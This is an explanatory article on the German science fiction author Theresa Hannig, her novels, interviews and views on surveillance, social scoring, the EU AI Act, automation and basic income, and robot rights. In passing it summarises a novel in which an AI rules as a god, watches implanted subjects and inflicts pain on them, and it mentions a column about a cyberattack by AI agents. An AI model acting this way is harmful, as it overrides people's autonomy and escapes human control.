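# Theresa Hannig's interviews, readings and talks on AI, surveillance and social scoring

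## Who is Theresa Hannig, and where do they speak about AI?

Theresa Hannig (born 1984) is a German science fiction author. Their novels deal with state surveillance, the automation of work and artificial intelligence, and Hannig also discusses these subjects in interviews, at readings and in workshops. They studied political science in Munich and, according to UKLitag's short agency biography, *Theresa Hannig*, worked in software development, project management and lighting design before becoming a full-time writer. In a long interview that the science fiction scholar Lars Schmeink published in *Der optimierte Mensch* (2020), Hannig says they spent two years at a company that made solar modules and built solar parks, then did the lighting design for a firm that sold induction lamps.

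The manuscript of Hannig's first novel, *Die Optimierer*, won the first Stefan Lübbe Prize in 2016, which led to a publishing contract. In 2018 the book won the Seraph, a German award for fantastic literature, as best debut. Hannig later won a second Seraph for *Pantopia*, and in 2023 they received the Tassilo Culture Prize of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the Munich daily.

Hannig also has practical experience of politics. In January 2024 they told Henning Breuer, in *Sustainability Foresight and Science Fiction* (2024), that they sat on their city's council, where much of the talk was about parking. Hannig thought it rational to plant trees and make room for bicycles because the city will get hotter, but the small shops objected that customers who could not park would stay away. Hannig contrasted futurists, who think in decades, with the butcher and the baker, who think about tomorrow's sales.

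### The novels

Hannig told Schmeink that they had studied politics to find out what holds the world together, but that the world seemed as complicated at the end as before. Much of it did not fit the usual theories, so they tried a story instead. They planned to transfer the just state of Plato's *Republic*, in which philosophers rule and guardians without property protect the city, to the modern world. This raised some technical problems, which Hannig solved by moving the date to 2052. They say they had no particular genre in mind.

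*Die Optimierer* ("The Optimisers", 2017) is set in a Federal Republic of Europe with an *Optimalwohlökonomie* ("economy of optimal welfare"). The state analyses its citizens and assigns each one the place it calculates to be best. Samson, who assesses other people's value to society, can no longer tolerate the contact lens that everyone uses to work, communicate and open doors. As he drifts out of the system, the police summon him because of a statistical warning.

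*Die Unvollkommenen* ("The Imperfect", 2019) begins five years later, when Samson has become an AI and rules as a god. His subjects have brain implants that let him watch them and cause them ecstasy or pain. Lila, who received her implants against her will, ends up with the power to decide between people who reject all AI, people who want to merge with it and robots that want equal rights.

These two books have two types of robot, with names that go back to Plato. A Basileus (Greek for "king") has the memories and character of a dead person, while a Custos (Latin for "guardian") is not based on a human.

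In *Pantopia* (2022), a programming error creates Einbug, a strong AI, which in Hannig's fiction means one with general understanding and a mind of its own. Einbug founds a world republic without nation states and steers its economy through the "world price", which includes the cost of the social and ecological damage a product causes.

*Parts Per Million* (2024) is about activists who want to bring those responsible for the climate catastrophe to justice by any means, and how such activism can turn into terrorism. Some months before publication, Hannig described it to Breuer as "a pretty harsh novel" and perhaps the logical step after *Pantopia*, since a vision of a better world sooner or later meets reality.

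Hannig has also published a thriller, *König und Meister* (2021), and writes a column for the Berlin daily *taz* called *Über Morgen*, a pun on the German for "about tomorrow" and "the day after tomorrow". A book of the same name followed in 2025. Theater an der Ruhr's *Über Morgen*, an announcement of a reading from the book, describes how Felix, a time traveller from 2125, visits the author and reports how people have long since solved the problems of the present. The column was still running in 2026, and Felix now comes from 2126. In *Wettrennen ins All* (June 2026), he describes the space travel of the next century, under a headline in which the FDP, Germany's liberal party, builds a moon base.

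Hannig's column of 30 September 2026, *Weltrettung im Jahr 2126* (2026), deals more directly with AI. It opens with the remark that the world has just narrowly escaped destruction by AI agents, and links those words to a *taz* article on a cyberattack by OpenAI bots in July. The narrator is growing more tense, and friends talk more and more about worst cases, emigration and stockpiling. Felix, a time traveller, describes a remedy from the future called the "World Destruction Games". The best players in the world compete in a quantum-controlled simulation to ruin the planet as effectively as they can, and humanity learns from the results to give up its self-destructive habits. The idea is a joke, but it makes a serious point about how imagining catastrophe can be useful. The narrator is partly invented, so a line from the column is weaker evidence of Hannig's opinions than an answer in an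 interview.

### Interviews, readings and workshops

Two interviews include Hannig's full answers. The earlier one, with Schmeink, was published on 2 June 2020 in *Zeitschrift für Fantastikforschung*, a peer-reviewed German journal for research on fantastic literature, together with Schmeink's essay on Hannig's first two novels. The questions range from surveillance and lost jobs to the rights of robots. All of Hannig's answers predate ChatGPT, and at least some are older than the publication date suggests, because Hannig describes GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as new.

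The second is the podcast that Breuer recorded on 10 January 2024 and published with a transcript. Breuer is a professor of business and media psychology in Berlin and runs an innovation consultancy. The conversation is in English and is mostly about the novel *Pantopia*, the prices it describes and what companies might learn from it. Breuer was not a detached interviewer, because Hannig had agreed to act as a "key influencer" for a European project on sustainability and corporate foresight in which Breuer was a partner, and Breuer used the podcast to welcome them to it. Breuer praises the novel throughout and questions Hannig's account of forecasting only once.

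The readings are harder to use as evidence because the hosts' announcements give the occasion and theme but not what Hannig said. In 2022 Hannig read from *Pantopia* at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar. The university's announcement, *Komm nach Pantopia. Hier sind alle willkommen!* ("Come to Pantopia. Everyone is welcome here!"), lists free entry, a discussion with Katrin Richter of the university library, and a livestream whose viewers could ask questions by chat. In the same year Hannig spoke at the conference of FIfF, a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility.

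Hannig later appeared with the science fiction author Aiki Mira at an evening event at the Haus der Kunst in Munich, part of the book festival Münchner Bücherschau. Rausgegangen's *Science-Fiction als Zukunftsfantasie?*, an events listing, gives the subjects as visions of the future, post-apocalyptic "hopepunk" and climate fiction. The listing is undated but mentions a prize that Mira won in 2024, so the talk took place in 2024 or later. Munich's *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had already reported on Hannig, covering a reading in June 2019 under the headline "Düstere Vision" ("Gloomy vision") and running an article called "Von der Dystopie zur Realität" ("From dystopia to reality") in March 2021.

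Theater an der Ruhr's *Spielplan* (2025) lists two events with Hannig at the theatre in Mülheim on Sunday 16 November: an hour-long workshop at 3 p.m. and a reading from *Über Morgen* at 7 p.m. Both were part of a month of plays, parties and AI installations on the theme of utopia. In *Utopie*, the theatre explains that it chose the theme because, amid ecological, political and social crises, people have come to see the future more as a threat than as something they can shape.

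The workshop asked participants to invent "anti-dystopian" scenarios. Isabella Hermann's *Das Konzept der Anti-Dystopie als Narrativ für die Zukunft*, which is not about Hannig, defines the idea. Hermann argues that a utopia cannot correct a dystopia, because a perfect society always excludes those who cannot or do not want to belong to it. An anti-dystopian stance lies between utopia and dystopia and accepts that the future will be chaotic and contradictory, but not necessarily bad. According to Theater an der Ruhr's *Beyond dystopia*, Hannig's workshop set realistic technology aside in favour of funny and bizarre ideas, so it probably reveals little about Hannig's views on actual AI systems.

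Hannig says they especially like reading in schools, where *Die Optimierer* suits German lessons in the tenth or eleventh year. They told Schmeink that some pupils know a good deal about data and surveillance, while others have only a vague sense of threat. Hannig tries to talk with pupils about particular changes in the law, and to argue them out of what Hannig calls the "ewiges eh", the "eternal anyway": I can't change anything anyway, there's no point anyway, it was always like this anyway.

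### What the stories are for

Hannig, who has a degree in politics, explains the choice to write novels to Schmeink by starting with Edward Bulwer-Lytton's saying that the pen is mightier than the sword. Hannig argues that however much power a ruler or a state has today, nobody who personally felt it will be alive in a hundred years, whereas stories can last for millennia and spread across the world. Hannig also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that humans differ from other animals chiefly in their ability to make up abstract ideas, or stories, and to cooperate in large groups because of them. The contrast between rulers and stories seems overdrawn, because borders and carbon emissions also outlive the people who decided on them, and the climate is one of Hannig's main subjects.

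Hannig says that people cannot think abstractly without language, and that growing up with certain terms makes some patterns of thought possible and others impossible. It matters a great deal whether somebody thinks about the "climate catastrophe" or the "climate swindle". Hannig also uses language this way in the novels. The fictional European state has "Good Laws", so a citizen who called them bad would seem to be talking nonsense. Destroying a robot has its own verb, *verleben*, formed from the German word for living, which hints that a robot is more than advanced technology. The robots themselves speak only of "biological" and "digital" humans, thereby claiming the rights of persons.

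Few linguists would agree with Hannig that a missing word makes a thought impossible. Only the weaker claim, that words influence thought, has decent support. The Good Laws illustrate the weaker claim, since any reader of the novel can see that the laws may be bad despite their name.

Hannig argues that because words have power, artists have a responsibility to make people aware of problems such as machines that can suffer. Stories can inspire engineers and influence whether the public accepts or rejects a technology. Hannig therefore wants stories from as many points of view as possible, including those that readers couldn't otherwise experience because of their birth, age or upbringing. Schmeink goes a little further in the essay by emphasizing timing, and concludes that authors can help society prepare for artificial life by exploring its ethics before it arrives.

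Hannig finds the subject difficult to convey because people either fear that AI will take over the world or cannot see what harm an algorithm could do by analysing their data. To interest them, Hannig believes, an author needs drastic scenarios that do not sound too much like science fiction, and has to inform without frightening. Hannig is happy to leave part of that job to specialists such as Katharina Zweig, who teaches socioinformatics in Kaiserslautern.

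By 2024 Hannig was worried that science fiction had too many drastic scenarios. They gave Breuer a rough estimate that 80 or 90 percent of the genre is dystopian, and said this was because the end of the world is exciting and fairly easy to write. They called the result "disaster porn". Their own first two novels are dystopias too, and *Pantopia* was a deliberate change of direction. When Hannig presented it at a conference in Dresden, in the former East Germany, around 2022, the audience was sceptical and told them "We've already done this." Hannig thinks this was because East German science fiction had been utopian as a matter of state doctrine, and its readers wanted no more of it after the state collapsed. Western authors had gone straight to dystopia. Hannig did see a small revival of hopeful writing in 2023, mostly under the label "solarpunk".

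### Stories for a maker of household appliances

Hannig has written some of her scenarios for paying clients through science fiction prototyping, in which a company or public body hires authors to write stories about a future that concerns it. Hannig told Breuer that the client supplies a set of rules, inventions or social developments, and several authors write from the same starting point. They then discuss their texts with the scientists, and the different stories prompt further ideas. Hannig believes this method can look further ahead than forecasting, because scientists risk their credibility if they predict more than five or ten years ahead, while novelists don't.

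One client, the appliance maker Bosch-Siemens Haushaltsgeräte, asked Hannig for a story set 15 years in the future about its "personas", the invented typical customers that designers use. A few basic facts were fixed, and Hannig invented the rest, including the personas' pasts, relationships, conflicts and adventures. Hannig says the story gave the designers and engineers things to think about that nobody had raised in earlier discussions. That is plausible, because a character who has to get through a day in a kitchen will run into things that a list of features leaves out. But Hannig names no appliance that changed as a result and doesn't report what the company thought of the exercise.

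Breuer did not accept the contrast with science, because researchers also study the distant future and use creative methods to do it. In Breuer's view, such work is valid because researchers disclose how they arrived at their assumptions and involve the people whom the result concerns. Short story writers do not normally do either. The feedback rounds that Hannig describes would partly meet these standards if the writers also explained their choices there.

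Hannig sees the author's independence as a further advantage, saying that an outsider is driven by creativity and not by the company's profit. They concede that authors work for their own profit, and a hired author has some reason to keep the client happy. Hannig also makes a more modest argument that does not depend on the author's independence. At a conference on the future of work during the pandemic, a local politician said they were surprised by how things had developed, and another science fiction author replied that a reader of science fiction would not have been. Hannig agrees, but says the genre does not predict anything. Someone who has read many stories may have come across the real future in one of them, although they could not have known beforehand which one.

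## What does Hannig object to in surveillance and social scoring?

Hannig told Schmeink that they reject surveillance in any form. They used to buy new devices and software early to experiment with, but worries about data protection have made them more cautious. They refuse to have a voice assistant from Google, Apple or Amazon because they do not want "Wanzen" (listening bugs) overhearing every conversation. They also try to avoid social media connected with Facebook.

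At the time of the interview, Hannig owned a virtual reality headset and a 3D printer and was very keen on electric scooters, so they do not dislike technology in general. They do dislike the almost religious hype around Apple, and how its design takes options and decisions away from users for the sake of supposed simplicity.

### WhatsApp and consent

A few weeks before the interview, Hannig installed WhatsApp, with great regret and under protest, because the social disadvantages of staying off it had become too great for them and their family. Hannig worries that about a quarter of humanity communicates through a service that belongs to one company and earns it vast sums, and that people who don't want to use it cannot join the conversation.

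This implies an argument about consent, though Hannig does not make it herself. A messenger becomes more useful as more people join, and life without it becomes more awkward. If a school class organises everything in one app, parents who refuse to use it miss the messages. People end up accepting the terms, whatever they think of them, because they need the app. The number of users is therefore poor evidence of how many approve of what the company does with their data.

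Hannig had a choice about joining WhatsApp, but consent is a weak justification for collecting data if refusing means losing touch with people. That holds even if this social pressure is not coercion, just as people are not coerced into buying a phone because everyone else has one. A clearer consent form would not have helped Hannig, who understood the problem and joined anyway. It would help more if people could reach WhatsApp users from another service.

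The rejection of surveillance "in any form" goes further than this argument. A court-ordered phone tap on a murder suspect is also surveillance, and it doesn't require the suspect's consent. Hannig does not tell Schmeink whether such taps should be abolished too. Jung-Gohlke (2021), in *Die Optimierer Unterrichtsmaterialien*, a set of teaching materials on Hannig's website, quotes Hannig as saying "Durch Überwachung wird der Bürger zum Untertan" ("Surveillance turns the citizen into a subject"), but doesn't give the occasion. Jung-Gohlke's own explanation is that people who know the state is storing records of their actions have to fear that it will one day use them as evidence. Nobody knows who will govern later, and Jung-Gohlke points to political developments in Poland and Turkey. This is a good argument against storing everybody's data, but a weaker one against tapping one suspect's phone.

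### How the state watches people in *Die Optimierer*

Surveillance in the novel starts with a free contact lens. Powered by body heat and the salt in tears, the lens is always online and lays a half-transparent display over what the wearer sees. Its software runs on servers. Everything wearers see and hear goes to the data centres of the Agency for Life Counselling, which can follow the population's activities in real time.

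The state combines these recordings with facial recognition, cameras and location tracking. According to Jung-Gohlke, it uses the results to direct traffic, work out people's basic income from what they consume and create new jobs from what they do in their free time. The novel's media call the software "Blockwart", after the Nazi party's lowest-ranking officials, who were each responsible for a block of houses.

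An adviser, which is Samson's job, then uses the data to assign each citizen a place. Under the novel's constitution, everyone has the right and the duty to take a place that suits their abilities and inclinations. The first consultation is free, but clients have to accept the result, and the state punishes them if they lie. Changing jobs afterwards is difficult.

The police use the data as well. They keep statistics on what people did before they committed crimes against the state, and they receive a "statistical warning" when a citizen shows enough of the same factors. They tell Samson that this is basically like a weather forecast, but the summons changes what happens to him, while a forecast has no effect on the weather. He learns that he is to go to a re-education institution, runs away, and only then meets revolutionaries who are planning an attack on a politician. He declines to take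 part.

Schmeink connects the novel with Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, in which companies record people's behaviour and sell predictions of what they will do next. In Schmeink's reading, Hannig shows that a state can use the same surplus of data for authoritarian control. *Optimize Your Life!* (2023), an article comparing the novel with Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand*, adds that both books depict highly individualised societies, unlike the more common dystopias in which the individual counts for nothing. That fits *Die Optimierer*, where the state studies each person closely to find them a place of their own. The article also argues that surveillance capitalism becomes further entrenched in both novels. This fits Hannig's novel less well, because its state holds the data and has given up profit as its highest aim.

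### Samson without the lens

Once the pain makes Samson take out his lens, he cannot call a lift or get into his own flat, because the manual controls are gone. People can live without a lens in this society. Samson's parents make him remove his when he visits, and some women on the underground do not wear one. But people without a lens are excluded, as Hannig's family was without WhatsApp.

Samson also becomes a suspect. Schmeink counts the missing lens among the signs of withdrawal that lead to the police summons, and puts "refusal" in quotation marks because Samson never meant to refuse anything. The data don't show whether someone has left out a lens because of a sore eye or as a political protest.

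The sequel extends the argument about consent. Jung-Gohlke (2021) explains in *Lehrerhandreichung Die Unvollkommenen* that a set of chips behind the ear has replaced the lens. People have the chips implanted voluntarily to belong to the community, and "Privatmann" ("private man") has become a term of abuse. The state forces Lila to have the implants, but Samson can control the volunteers' feelings as well as hers.

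### How the social points work

Citizens of the novel's Europe also have a points score. They gain points by clearing snow, reading to old people or saving a life. They also gain them by helping the police, informing on enemies of the system or removing stickers from robots, so a kind neighbour and an informer could both have high scores. They lose points for eating meat, starting an engine loudly, separating from a partner or lying to a security robot.

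Anyone with fewer than 500 points cannot work for a state agency. Below 400, a person becomes a "pireter Bürger", a citizen with restricted rights, who may not vote, drink alcohol or have children and must be at home from eight in the evening. Below 300, the state sends them to the "Internat" ("boarding school"), the re-education institution. Samson begins 20 points short of the 1,000 needed for a promotion, and Jung-Gohlke has traced what happens next:

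| Event | Change | Samson's score |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the novel | | 980 |
| Separation from his girlfriend | −40 | 940 |
| Both parents punished for eating meat | −240 | 700 |
| Two parking offences and a forbidden visit to his parents | −20 | 680 |
| Proceedings over a client's suicide begin | −300 | 380 |
| Kicking a car, not taking tablets, lying and denying the lie | −17 | 363 |
| Proceedings end | +300 | 663 |
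| Penalty for causing the death through negligence | −500 | 163 |

Samson loses most of his points over the client's death, but he would still have finished on 403 and kept his full rights if his parents' dinner had not lost him another 240 points for being related to two offenders. He also first falls below 400 while the proceedings are still open, so he loses the vote before anyone has established his guilt.

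Once he is below the line, the score makes recovery harder. Other people can see his status through their lenses and may lose points if they associate with him. A passenger on a train calls him scum, and a colleague wants nothing more to do with him. Geller's Munich law dissertation, *Social Scoring durch Staaten* (2022), lists such downward spirals among the problems of real state scoring, along with discrimination, errors and an appearance of objectivity.

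### The Good Laws

Hannig named the rules behind all this the "Good Laws" so that criticism of them would sound like nonsense. The name already calls the laws good, so a critic has to dispute the name before the law itself, and can easily seem not to understand the language. Other terms in the novel work similarly. The "boarding school" is a place of detention, and "life counselling" ends in a decision the client has to accept.

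Citizens may still complain through "correction notes", which report faults so that the state can improve the system, and they earn points for writing them. Samson writes these notes enthusiastically and, long after his fall has begun, still hopes that the system's own procedures will rehabilitate him. He can call what is happening to him an error, but he finds it very hard to see it as an injustice.

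A flattering name alone would not achieve this. In 2019 Germany introduced a childcare law that the government promoted as the "Gute-KiTa-Gesetz" ("Good Day-Care Law"), and opponents still criticised it freely. In the novel, critics also risk their jobs and civil rights.

### What Hannig tells pupils

Hannig uses the novel in schools to explain profiling, which means drawing conclusions about a person from their data, and to give pupils a better idea of what their own data are worth. The conversations about new laws have the same purpose, although she does not name any particular law to Schmeink.

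Jung-Gohlke's materials suggest how such a lesson can work. Pupils search for the same word at home and compare the first three results, or check which apps on their phones can access the camera, location and contacts. They also read a 2018 article from the weekly *Die Zeit* about a study of card payments by 1.1 million people. The researchers had no names or card numbers, but they could single out 90 percent of the buyers from the places and times of four purchases. The study is probably more persuasive than a contact lens in 2052 to pupils who say they have nothing to hide, because they may already pay by card.

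Hannig also encourages pupils to take part in politics instead of giving in to the "eternal anyway". To show what one person can do, Hannig cites the climate activist Greta Thunberg and asks people to imagine ten million Gretas. The decision to install WhatsApp, made after Hannig found that holding out changed nothing, does not contradict this advice. A family that boycotts a messenger mostly harms itself, which is a reason to put more effort into politics, where voters can change the rules for everyone, than into private abstention.

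### The comparison with China

Jung-Gohlke wrote in 2021 that China's social scoring system strongly resembled the one in *Die Optimierer*, with points for phoning one's parents and deductions for crossing at a red light. Jung-Gohlke wants pupils to see that the novel is not unrealistic, but adds that China had no uniform scheme and was trying out different ones in different regions. Hannig herself mentions neither China nor any European data law in the interview with Schmeink.

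Many people had expected something closer to the novel. In 2018 *Social control 4.0*, an article in the German political monthly Blätter, described a plan to give every Chinese citizen a score by 2020, but that year ended without a unified national score. The article's most detailed example, Sesame Credit, was a commercial programme run by the online retailer Alibaba. Customers who signed up received between 350 and 950 points, and those who scored well could get loans without a deposit.

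China's social credit system consists mainly of separate registers and lists. Geller describes it as fragmented and more complicated than its dystopian image, with blacklists for offenders and red lists for people whose conduct the authorities want to reward. Some cities have also tried scores. Officials celebrated Rongcheng's scheme as a success, Suzhou drew criticism for following it, and Shanghai's app was voluntary. Geller thinks these schemes had little effect. Much of the system also concerns businesses. In *The CCP sets the criteria for China's credit rating 'plus'*, an interview on the MERICS website, Mareike Ohlberg says the system is used to assess credit risks, make companies follow environmental standards and discourage political dissent.

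China's system can be harmful even without a national score. Blätter reports that by March 2018 the authorities had stopped more than nine million people from flying because of negative entries, which a blacklist can do without any points. China does not have the novel's single number, which connects a parking offence with the right to vote.

Jung-Gohlke also suggests that in a very unequal society, total surveillance might improve life for most people, because everyone would be equally unfree and corruption would be harder. *Die Optimierer* gives a reason to doubt this by showing that the people in charge of the records can escape them. Samson discovers that the politician Ercan Böser cheated in his consultation, and reports it. Böser then secretly removes papers from the agency's archive, and Samson hears that his report never arrived.

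Gapski and Packard (2021), in *Super Scoring*, observe that scoring is gaining importance in Western societies too. Geller's examples of state scoring in the EU include job placement, welfare, school choice, policing and border control. Samson's job is more like job placement than like anything in the Chinese blacklists.

### What the EU's AI Act would ban

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring and crime prediction since 2 February 2025. The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. Geller divides social scoring into collecting the data, calculating the score and applying it, and the ban depends on how the score is applied.

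Samson's case would meet both conditions if the Blockwart software calculates the points. He loses civil rights partly because his parents ate meat, which has nothing to do with voting, and the punishment is far too severe for anything he did at their table. A small deduction for bad parking would probably be legal if it affected only his parking permit. The AI Act would probably not prohibit a points list that officials kept by hand either, because it only regulates AI.

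The other ban applies to AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The statistical warning seems to be a clear example, since the police have no evidence that Samson is planning a crime and infer it from the way he lives. They could still use AI to support a human assessment that was already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

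Neither ban would stop the agency from recording what people see and hear, which falls mainly under data protection law and fundamental rights. The Act also permits AI in recruitment, under strict requirements, so it would not forbid software that recommends a job. Forcing someone to accept the job would violate the freedom to choose an occupation in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The novel's government might also try to avoid the Act altogether, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security. Ordinary police work is not exempt, but the warnings in *Die Optimierer* concern crimes that endanger the state. A government that calls its own laws good would probably treat such warnings as a matter of national security.

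## What does Hannig say about lost jobs and machines that could feel?

The agency in *Die Optimierer* can tell some people that it has no place for them because robots do most of the simple work. When Schmeink asked whether automation would one day take everyone's job, and which jobs were safer, Hannig first talked about her own job and Schmeink's.

Hannig had always thought a writer's job was safe, whatever happened. Then they read a text by GPT-2 about the discovery of unicorns. It was mostly grammatical, and Hannig found it logical, interesting and funny. They wondered what kind of stories people would be reading in ten, twenty or thirty years. The text made GPT-2 look better than it was, since a person had written the opening and OpenAI's researchers needed ten tries to get the rest, but Hannig was still right to take it as a warning.

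By June 2026, Stern was asking in the headline of *Literatur und KI* (2026) whether the machine already writes better. In December, the editor Katharina Picandet spoke to Kreutzträger (2026), in *Lektorin spricht über KI in der Buchbranche*, about the book trade's struggle to deal with AI, and called the situation terribly bitter for everyone involved. Hannig has made no known public statement since ChatGPT's release about whether writers' jobs are safe. Her unicorn remark was a first reaction to an early model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as her opinion of current ones.

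### From automation to a basic income

Hannig has no doubt that automation and AI will sooner or later take many jobs. Hannig told Schmeink that whatever is possible and promises a profit will be done, and that nobody can stop this, but society has to think about how to deal with it. The present welfare system idealises full employment, and Hannig sees no point in keeping it once robots work far more cheaply and efficiently than people. In the long run, Hannig expects it to be normal for a large part of the population to work little or not at all. Hannig therefore considers an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, unavoidable. It would keep the social peace and distribute the robots' profits fairly.

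Hannig's claim that nobody can stop automation is hard to reconcile with the campaign against the "eternal anyway". Hannig seems to mean that politics can determine who gets the profits from automation, but not whether it happens. But taxes and labour laws also affect whether automation is profitable, so voters probably have more influence over it than Hannig suggests.

The size of the job losses is also less certain than Hannig suggests. Jung-Gohlke cites a 2018 study by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency and expects computers and machines to replace about a quarter of the jobs covered by social insurance before long. But the study was about the *potential* for substitution. An employer may keep workers a machine could replace because the machine costs too much or customers dislike it, and may hire others for new tasks. In Surplus' *KI wird Arbeit nicht überflüssig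 machen*, the economic sociologist Florian Butollo even expects an era in which workers are scarce.

Employment studies from 2026 give mixed results on whether AI is already leaving fewer jobs for young people. Hannig's forecast is about the long run, though, so a few years of hiring figures could not confirm or refute it.

Even if Hannig is right about the jobs, that alone doesn't justify a basic income. In a conversation published by the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, the non-fiction author Thomas Ramge calls the basic income a charming idea because it would let people think about what they want from life apart from money. But he says Germany doesn't need it as a safety net, because people who lose their jobs receive unemployment insurance and then basic support, which is about as high as the basic incomes usually proposed.

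Hannig can answer this, because she is arguing about a future in which most people have no job to return to. Jung-Gohlke points out that the German benefit of the time was meant as a stopgap and that the authorities could cut it if someone turned down a job. That condition makes little sense when there are hardly any jobs to turn down. Unemployment insurance would also run short of money, since employees and employers pay for it out of wages.

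Hannig doesn't tell Schmeink where the money for a basic income would come from, but the payment only shares out the robots' profits if the robots' owners pay for it. If the state financed it through a higher sales tax, the recipients would pay for much of it themselves. Maurice Höfgen proposed a more fitting source in another taz column in August 2026, a tax on the productivity gains of machines.

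Trials of a basic income can't settle the question either. According to FRIBIS, a basic income research institute in Freiburg, the German Institute for Economic Research followed 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years. The trial could show what people do with extra income when jobs are plentiful and they know the payments will end, but Hannig's argument concerns people who have permanently lost the chance of finding work.

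Jung-Gohlke's list of objections for classroom debate includes inflation, unfairness, laziness and the question of who will do the dirty work. In Hannig's future, robots do the dirty work, and laziness matters less because the economy no longer depends on most people working. Jung-Gohlke suggests a secret ballot on whether pupils with a modest basic income would spend their lives on the sofa or look for a job anyway.

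### Martina

Martina Fischer, a young woman in the first chapter of *Die Optimierer*, doesn't get to make this choice. She comes to Samson for advice and signs the contract without understanding that she will have to accept the result. Samson finds that she has no special abilities or interests and tells her that neither the state nor the economy needs her. He sends her into "Kontemplation" ("contemplation"), meaning she leaves working life. He says she may pursue her hobbies or just hang around and will keep receiving her basic income, but Martina kills herself.

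The name is cruelly ironic, because Plato considered the contemplative life the best one, and in the novel it is what remains for people whom robots have outclassed. Martina already had a basic income before the consultation, so she loses no money, but she does lose the prospect of being useful to somebody. Schmeink describes this using the work of the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who sort the hopes and fears in stories about AI into pairs. One pair is the hope for a life without work and the fear of becoming redundant, because people who lose their work may also lose their status, pride and purpose.

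Jung-Gohlke puts much of the blame on Samson's manners, arguing that he should have explained the contract properly and put the result more positively. In one exercise, pupils have to break the news to Martina in a way she could accept. Later in the novel, Samson receives a household robot with Martina's face and memories and asks it whether he is to blame for her death. The robot says no, but adds sharply that he knew from the start that only contemplation awaited her, still let her believe in a new beginning, and should have stopped her from signing.

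The robot's criticism is more fundamental than Jung-Gohlke's. Kinder words would have spared Martina an insult, but she would still have had no place in a country whose official greeting is "Everyone in their place". The state finds a use for her after she dies. Schmeink observes that the robot Martina has the abilities the living Martina lacked and needed for a meaningful existence.

But the story is not a fair test of a basic income. People who lose their jobs to a machine are not usually told officially that they are useless, and Martina might have coped with unemployment if nobody had humiliated her. Unemployment might also be less shameful if most people had no job. Still, her case shows a gap in Hannig's argument, which is about peace and fairness and does not mention what people would do all day.

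The Swiss ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger tries to fill this gap. Kromp and Gulnerits (2025), in *99 %*, report his view that if paid work disappears, society will need a basic income together with "Society-Time" and more room for meaning. In Die Furche's *Interview With Peter G. Kirchschlaeger* (2026), he calls for a basic income with conditions, whereas Hannig's has none. Having to meet a condition could show people like Martina that others still expect something of them. But an office would have to decide who has met it, and *Die Optimierer* is largely about what such an office might do.

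### Why Hannig would not upload their mind

Schmeink also asked about consciousness upload, the imagined transfer of a person's mind into a computer or an artificial body. Hannig does not object to improving the body. They think people are already cyborgs in a sense, because phones and computers extend human memory and abilities. They see the main bottleneck as having to type with ten fingers or two thumbs. If a surgeon offered Hannig a knee with an extra rotating function in thirty years, they would probably take it.

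Hannig is afraid of having their mind uploaded because they might then be unable to die. As a teenager they read Roald Dahl's story "William and Mary", in which a dead man's brain lives on with one eye attached, and the image of the brain in a jar stayed with them. Hannig says that life is wonderful, but they also take comfort in knowing that nothing worse than their own death can happen to them in the end. An uploaded person would lose that certainty and might lose control over their own mind and feelings. Hannig finds religious ideas of paradise eerie for the same reason and says that even heaven should have an emergency exit. They would happily live for several hundred years as a healthy human, although they expect that such long lives would be a huge problem for the planet. They joke that Schmeink should ask again in fifty years, when the end is near.

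A delete button, which a transhumanist might propose for uploads, would help only if the uploaded person controlled it and nobody else had a copy. In *Die Unvollkommenen*, Samson offers his subjects the "Reines Land" ("Pure Land"), a virtual paradise made of memories, thoughts and wishes, which he controls. Hannig took the name from Amitabha Buddhism, where the Pure Land is a temporary stage in which souls prepare for the last step to nirvana. She complains that reviewers saw only Christianity in it.

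Hannig's fear also assumes that the uploaded mind would be the same person. If it were only a copy, the original person would still die and somebody new would be trapped. Samson's mother, Anna, takes this view in the novel. She thinks her son died five years ago and refuses to speak to the monster that has his memories. The robot Martina leaves the question open, remarking that some supporters of robot rights would say it *is* Martina Fischer.

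### How the two kinds of robot suffer

Martina is a Basileus, a type of robot that can still suffer from the humiliations and disappointments of its human life. A Basileus can imitate other feelings, but it remembers the real ones and misses them forever. According to Jung-Gohlke's guide to the sequel, some of these robots cut themselves off from the network and destroyed themselves because they could not bear eternal life. Samson killed most of the others because their thinking did not fit his goals.

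Eoin Kophler, who helped develop the Basileus, had part of his own brain removed and built into a robot to test the idea. The experiment worked, but he now considers the whole type a grave mistake because its makers condemned what are basically human beings to endless life and unlimited knowledge. When he and Lila find the remains of a robot in the forest, he removes and destroys the chip that holds its character so that the being can finally die. Destroying the chip gives the robot the emergency exit that Hannig wants for heaven, but the robot needs somebody else to do it.

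A Custos, which has no human past to miss, suffers from its position in society. The manufacturer makes these robots look exactly like people so that customers will accept them, but people still treat them as machines, and some blow robots up or burn them at the stake. One Custos works as a waiter without wages and says he has no use for money because he gets whatever he needs as quickly as possible. Others have joined the League for Robot Rights, which demands equality, and wear a red number eleven in the eye to show pride in their digital origins.

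Schmeink uses the failure of the Basileus to argue against the transhumanist idea that the body is a replaceable container for the mind. He draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who holds that evolution has shaped human experience through the body, and suggests that a human character can't simply be moved into a machine. His argument fits the robots who go mad in their new bodies, but it doesn't explain why Kophler objects, since he would find endless life just as terrible for a human who kept the old body.

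### What the name "digital humans" does

The robots call themselves "digital humans" and so claim the rights of persons without having to argue for them. Anyone who accepts the term has agreed that the robots belong to humanity, and no longer needs to ask whether they feel anything. The Imperfect, an armed group that destroys robots, rejects the term because its members do not want to be murderers. Schmeink notes that the term lets Hannig set aside certain ethical and legal questions and show the robots as part of political life.

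One Custos puts it differently when Lila wants to visit Anna. He says that he really is a machine, then reverses a famous speech from Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*. In the play, the Jewish moneylender Shylock asks whether Jews do not bleed when Christians prick them, and whether they should not take revenge when Christians wrong them. The Custos says that robots do not bleed, are not supposed to take revenge, and resemble humans in everything but are never equal to them.

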